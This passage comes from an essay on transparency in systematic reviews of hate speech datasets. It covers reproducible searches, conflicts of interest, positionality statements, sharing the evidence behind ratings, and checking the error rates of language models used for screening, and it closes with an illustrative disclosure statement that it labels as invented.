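"Similar" was generous, because Li accepted any total within a factor of ten of the original.

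Some of the failures were the authors' fault, such as missing brackets or a list of terms with no rule for combining them. Others came from the databases. ScienceDirect, for instance, allows at most eight AND/OR operators in a field, so longer queries that once worked now fail. In one case the original team found 234 papers in a library where Li found 21, and Li could not tell whether the report was wrong or the library had changed.

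A saved list of search results would settle such cases, since it doesn't depend on the database staying the same. Exported records often contain copyrighted text, but a list of titles and identifiers may avoid that problem. Where the list is kept also matters, because nine of the reviews referred readers to a website or technical report for details of the search, and only one of those sources was still available.

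Searches are also poorly reported in medicine, despite its longer experience with PRISMA. In *Systematic review search strategies are poorly reported and not reproducible* (2023), Rethlefsen, Brigham and colleagues examined a random sample of 100 biomedical reviews with 453 database searches. Only 22 searches included all six details they looked for, and they could reproduce 47 to within 10% of the original number of results. One of the 100 reviews was fully reproducible. Their test was much stricter than Li's, so the figures don't show which field is worse.

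All three studies are about searches. None measures how often reviews publish the evidence behind their ratings, which matters more for a review like Wong's.

A team can also measure what its search misses. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a machine learning review, discloses that one author did the searching without registering a plan. It also reports that the search found 145 of 169 relevant papers the team already had (86%). The missed papers tended not to use the field's usual terms. A hate speech review might similarly miss papers that use only the terms "flaming" or "cyberbullying", and a reader who knows this can look for them separately.

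### Funding and rating one's own work

Page and colleagues cite evidence that medical reviews whose authors have financial interests more often favour the treatment under review. A hate speech review could have a similar problem if a company that sells moderation software paid for it, or gave the team free access to a model. The authors should name the funder and say whether it had any part in choosing the systems, rating them or approving the text.

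Rating one's own work is a more common risk, because the field is small. Debora Nozza, for example, is an author of both the review by Yu and colleagues and the SemEval 2019 dataset on hate against immigrants and women, which is the kind of dataset the review covers. Such overlap doesn't imply bias, and it would be hard to assemble an expert team without it, but readers should know who coded which papers.

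Page and colleagues quote a medical review in which two authors had run some of the trials. Neither rated the risk of bias in those trials, or in any other placebo-controlled trial in the review. Excluding them from the other trials too makes sense, since a person can favour their own study by rating competing studies harshly. In a small team, this may leave too few coders, and an outsider could then rate the papers.

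### Should review authors describe themselves?

A standpoint statement, often called a positionality statement, describes anything in the authors' background or beliefs that could affect their judgement. Yu and colleagues argue for considering these influences in dataset creators, whose training may shape how they define hate and whose own experience may affect which target groups they notice. Much of their evidence comes from studies of annotators. Background and beliefs may affect review authors in the same way, although those studies did not test them.

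How much a reviewer's background matters depends on the item being recorded. Two people with opposite politics should find the same threshold in a paper, but they could easily disagree about whether a dataset benefits the people it is supposed to protect, which is one of the things Wong had to decide. Wong discloses belonging to communities that online hate often targets and promises fuller details after anonymous peer review, but the published paper doesn't include them.

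Reviewers have good reasons to be reluctant to disclose personal details. A statement can reveal someone's religion, sexuality or disability, and people who study online hate have more reason than most to fear harassment. A sole author can't keep these details private by reporting only totals for a team. Knowing which groups a person belongs to also says little about what they think, and Sap and colleagues found that annotators' beliefs mattered more to their ratings than their race did. Some readers will also use a statement as an excuse to dismiss a finding without looking at the evidence.

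These objections apply strongly to a list of identities, but much less to a few sentences on relevant experience and commitments. Readers of a hate speech review would find it useful to know whether an author had worked as a moderator, advised a platform or campaigned for stricter rules, and which languages the team could read. Disclosing anything more private should be voluntary. A second coder with a different outlook is more useful than any statement, because comparing the two sets of ratings shows whether outlook made a difference.

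### Withholding the evidence

Wong withheld the evidence behind the ratings to protect the reputations of both the systems' developers and the review's own authors. Protecting the reviewers is a weak reason, since anyone who publishes criticism should expect others to check it. The wish to protect developers deserves more sympathy, because students write many dataset papers, a zero beside someone's name is easy to quote out of context, and the rating may be wrong.

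But the chance that the rating may be wrong is a reason to publish the evidence alongside the scores, so that the developers can see what the rater missed. The evidence comes from papers and repositories that are already public, so quoting it would expose very little. Wong offers to send it on request, but that works only while someone is answering the requests.

A better way to protect developers is to let them correct errors before the review is published. The review team sends each group its draft ratings with the supporting passages, allows perhaps four weeks for a reply, and publishes any disagreement that remains. Developers can correct facts but can't veto a rating. This might well have caught Wong's apparent error in crediting the competition tweets to the wrong team.

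Contacting teams also introduces bias, because teams that reply will look better than teams that don't. Suppose 25 of 40 papers report an ethics review. The review authors write to the other 15 teams, nine reply, and six of those had approval. The review should then report that 25 papers disclosed an ethics review and that six more teams confirmed one privately. Merging these into "31 of 40" would mix what papers disclose with what teams did, and the six teams that didn't reply would still be unaccounted for.

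Other compromises have greater drawbacks. A review can publish totals for each item without naming any system, but then nobody can check a rating or use the review to choose a dataset. Removing the names but keeping the quoted passages doesn't hide the systems' identities, because a web search for a passage will find the paper. If the evidence can't be public, an independent researcher could recode a random sample from the full file and publish how closely the new ratings match the originals.

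Some material should stay private, such as emails whose senders have not agreed to publication and passages that repeat an abusive post and name its victim. The review can list what it left out and why.

### Language models as screeners and coders

Review teams increasingly use language models to choose papers and extract facts from them. *PRISMA-LLM* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) analysed 888 papers on automating reviews, published up to June 2025. Since 2023, 9% of the papers that used language models reported no evaluation of how well the automation worked, compared with 38% of those that used ready-made review software. Of 118 language model papers with a purely positive verdict, 52% also mentioned that the system was not yet reliable enough, or did not perform well enough, for its intended use.

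Errors in screening are hard to see because nobody reads the papers that a model rejects. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research on student feedback, used two models to screen papers. Both models selected 424 of the 429 papers that passed. People added the other five after finding them among the wrongly excluded papers in a hand-labelled sample. The review acknowledges that these five don't put an upper limit on how many relevant papers remain among the records that both models rejected and nobody labelled.

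A random sample of the rejected records can be used to estimate how many relevant papers a model missed. Suppose a search returns 3,000 records. A model keeps 300, of which 200 turn out to be relevant, and rejects 2,700. Two people read 300 of the rejects and find three relevant papers, or 1%. The model has therefore rejected about 27 relevant papers, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9 to 78. It classified about 96% of all records correctly but found only about 88% of the relevant papers (200 of 227), and the true figure could be as low as 72%.

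People miss papers too. One review quoted by Page and colleagues cites a study in which a single person screening abstracts missed up to 13% of the relevant ones. The model in the example performs about as well as a person who misses that many, so a team might reasonably use it as one of two screeners.

A tool that codes papers needs a separate test for each item of the rubric, because it can do well on most items and fail completely on one. The program used by Erfan and colleagues failed in this way on intended use. Judgements about hateful content can also be difficult. The best model that Ocampo and colleagues tried often disagreed with an expert about which claims in hateful messages were worth fact-checking, though coding papers is a different task.

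One precaution is to make the model copy out the passage behind each code, and to check automatically that the passage appears in the paper. This catches invented quotations, but it can't verify a code of "not reported", which has no passage to copy, so people should check a larger share of those codes. Well-known datasets need extra care because the model may have been trained on later criticism of them and may attribute its findings to the original paper.

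Zabaleta and Lin propose a 16-item checklist for reviews of this kind. It is not an official PRISMA extension, and nobody has yet tested it with users. The most important details for a hate speech review are:

- the model's exact version, the dates of use and the settings
- the full prompt, and whether the model read abstracts or whole papers
- how many records the model handled alone, how many people handled alone, and how many both did
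- the error rate for each task on a hand-coded sample, including a sample of rejected papers
- who made the final decision when a person and the model disagreed
- any free credits or private access from the model's developer.

Zabaleta and Lin sort workflows into five levels by technical complexity, but they stress that the levels don't measure risk. A simple tool that rejects papers without human review can do more damage to a review than a complex one that drafts paragraphs for people to check.

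### A model statement

The review below, its figures and its language model, Larch 2.1, are invented. A statement of this length would fit at the end of most papers, with the details in an archive.

> We registered this review of hate speech dataset papers on OSF on 2 February 2026, when two of us had already read 11 of the papers. We made one change to the plan. On 14 April, after the pilot, we stopped counting a citation as a full definition because coders disagreed about it. We searched Scopus, the ACM Digital Library and the ACL Anthology on 9 March 2026, and found 27 of the 30 relevant papers that we knew beforehand. We used the language model Larch 2.1 to screen the titles and abstracts, and it rejected 1,560 of the 1,800 results. Two of us read the other 240 and a random 300 of the rejects, where we found two relevant papers and added them. We estimate that about eight more remain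 among the rejects we did not read (95% confidence interval 2 to 30). We included 60 papers. Two people rated each one independently, without a language model, and their agreement ranged from 78% for annotators' background (kappa 0.55) to 98% for the platform. We sent all 60 teams their draft ratings and allowed four weeks. Thirty-three replied, and we corrected nine ratings. Facts that we know only from a reply are in a separate column. The archive has the query for each database, all the search results, the screening prompt and settings, 41 near misses with reasons, the rubric, and both sets of ratings with the passage behind each one. We have withheld six emails at the senders' request. Our university paid for the work and had no say in it. One of us helped to create two of the datasets and rated no papers. One of us moderated a forum for three years, and two have advised a charity that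 supports victims of hate crime. We read English, German and Spanish, and excluded papers in other languages.
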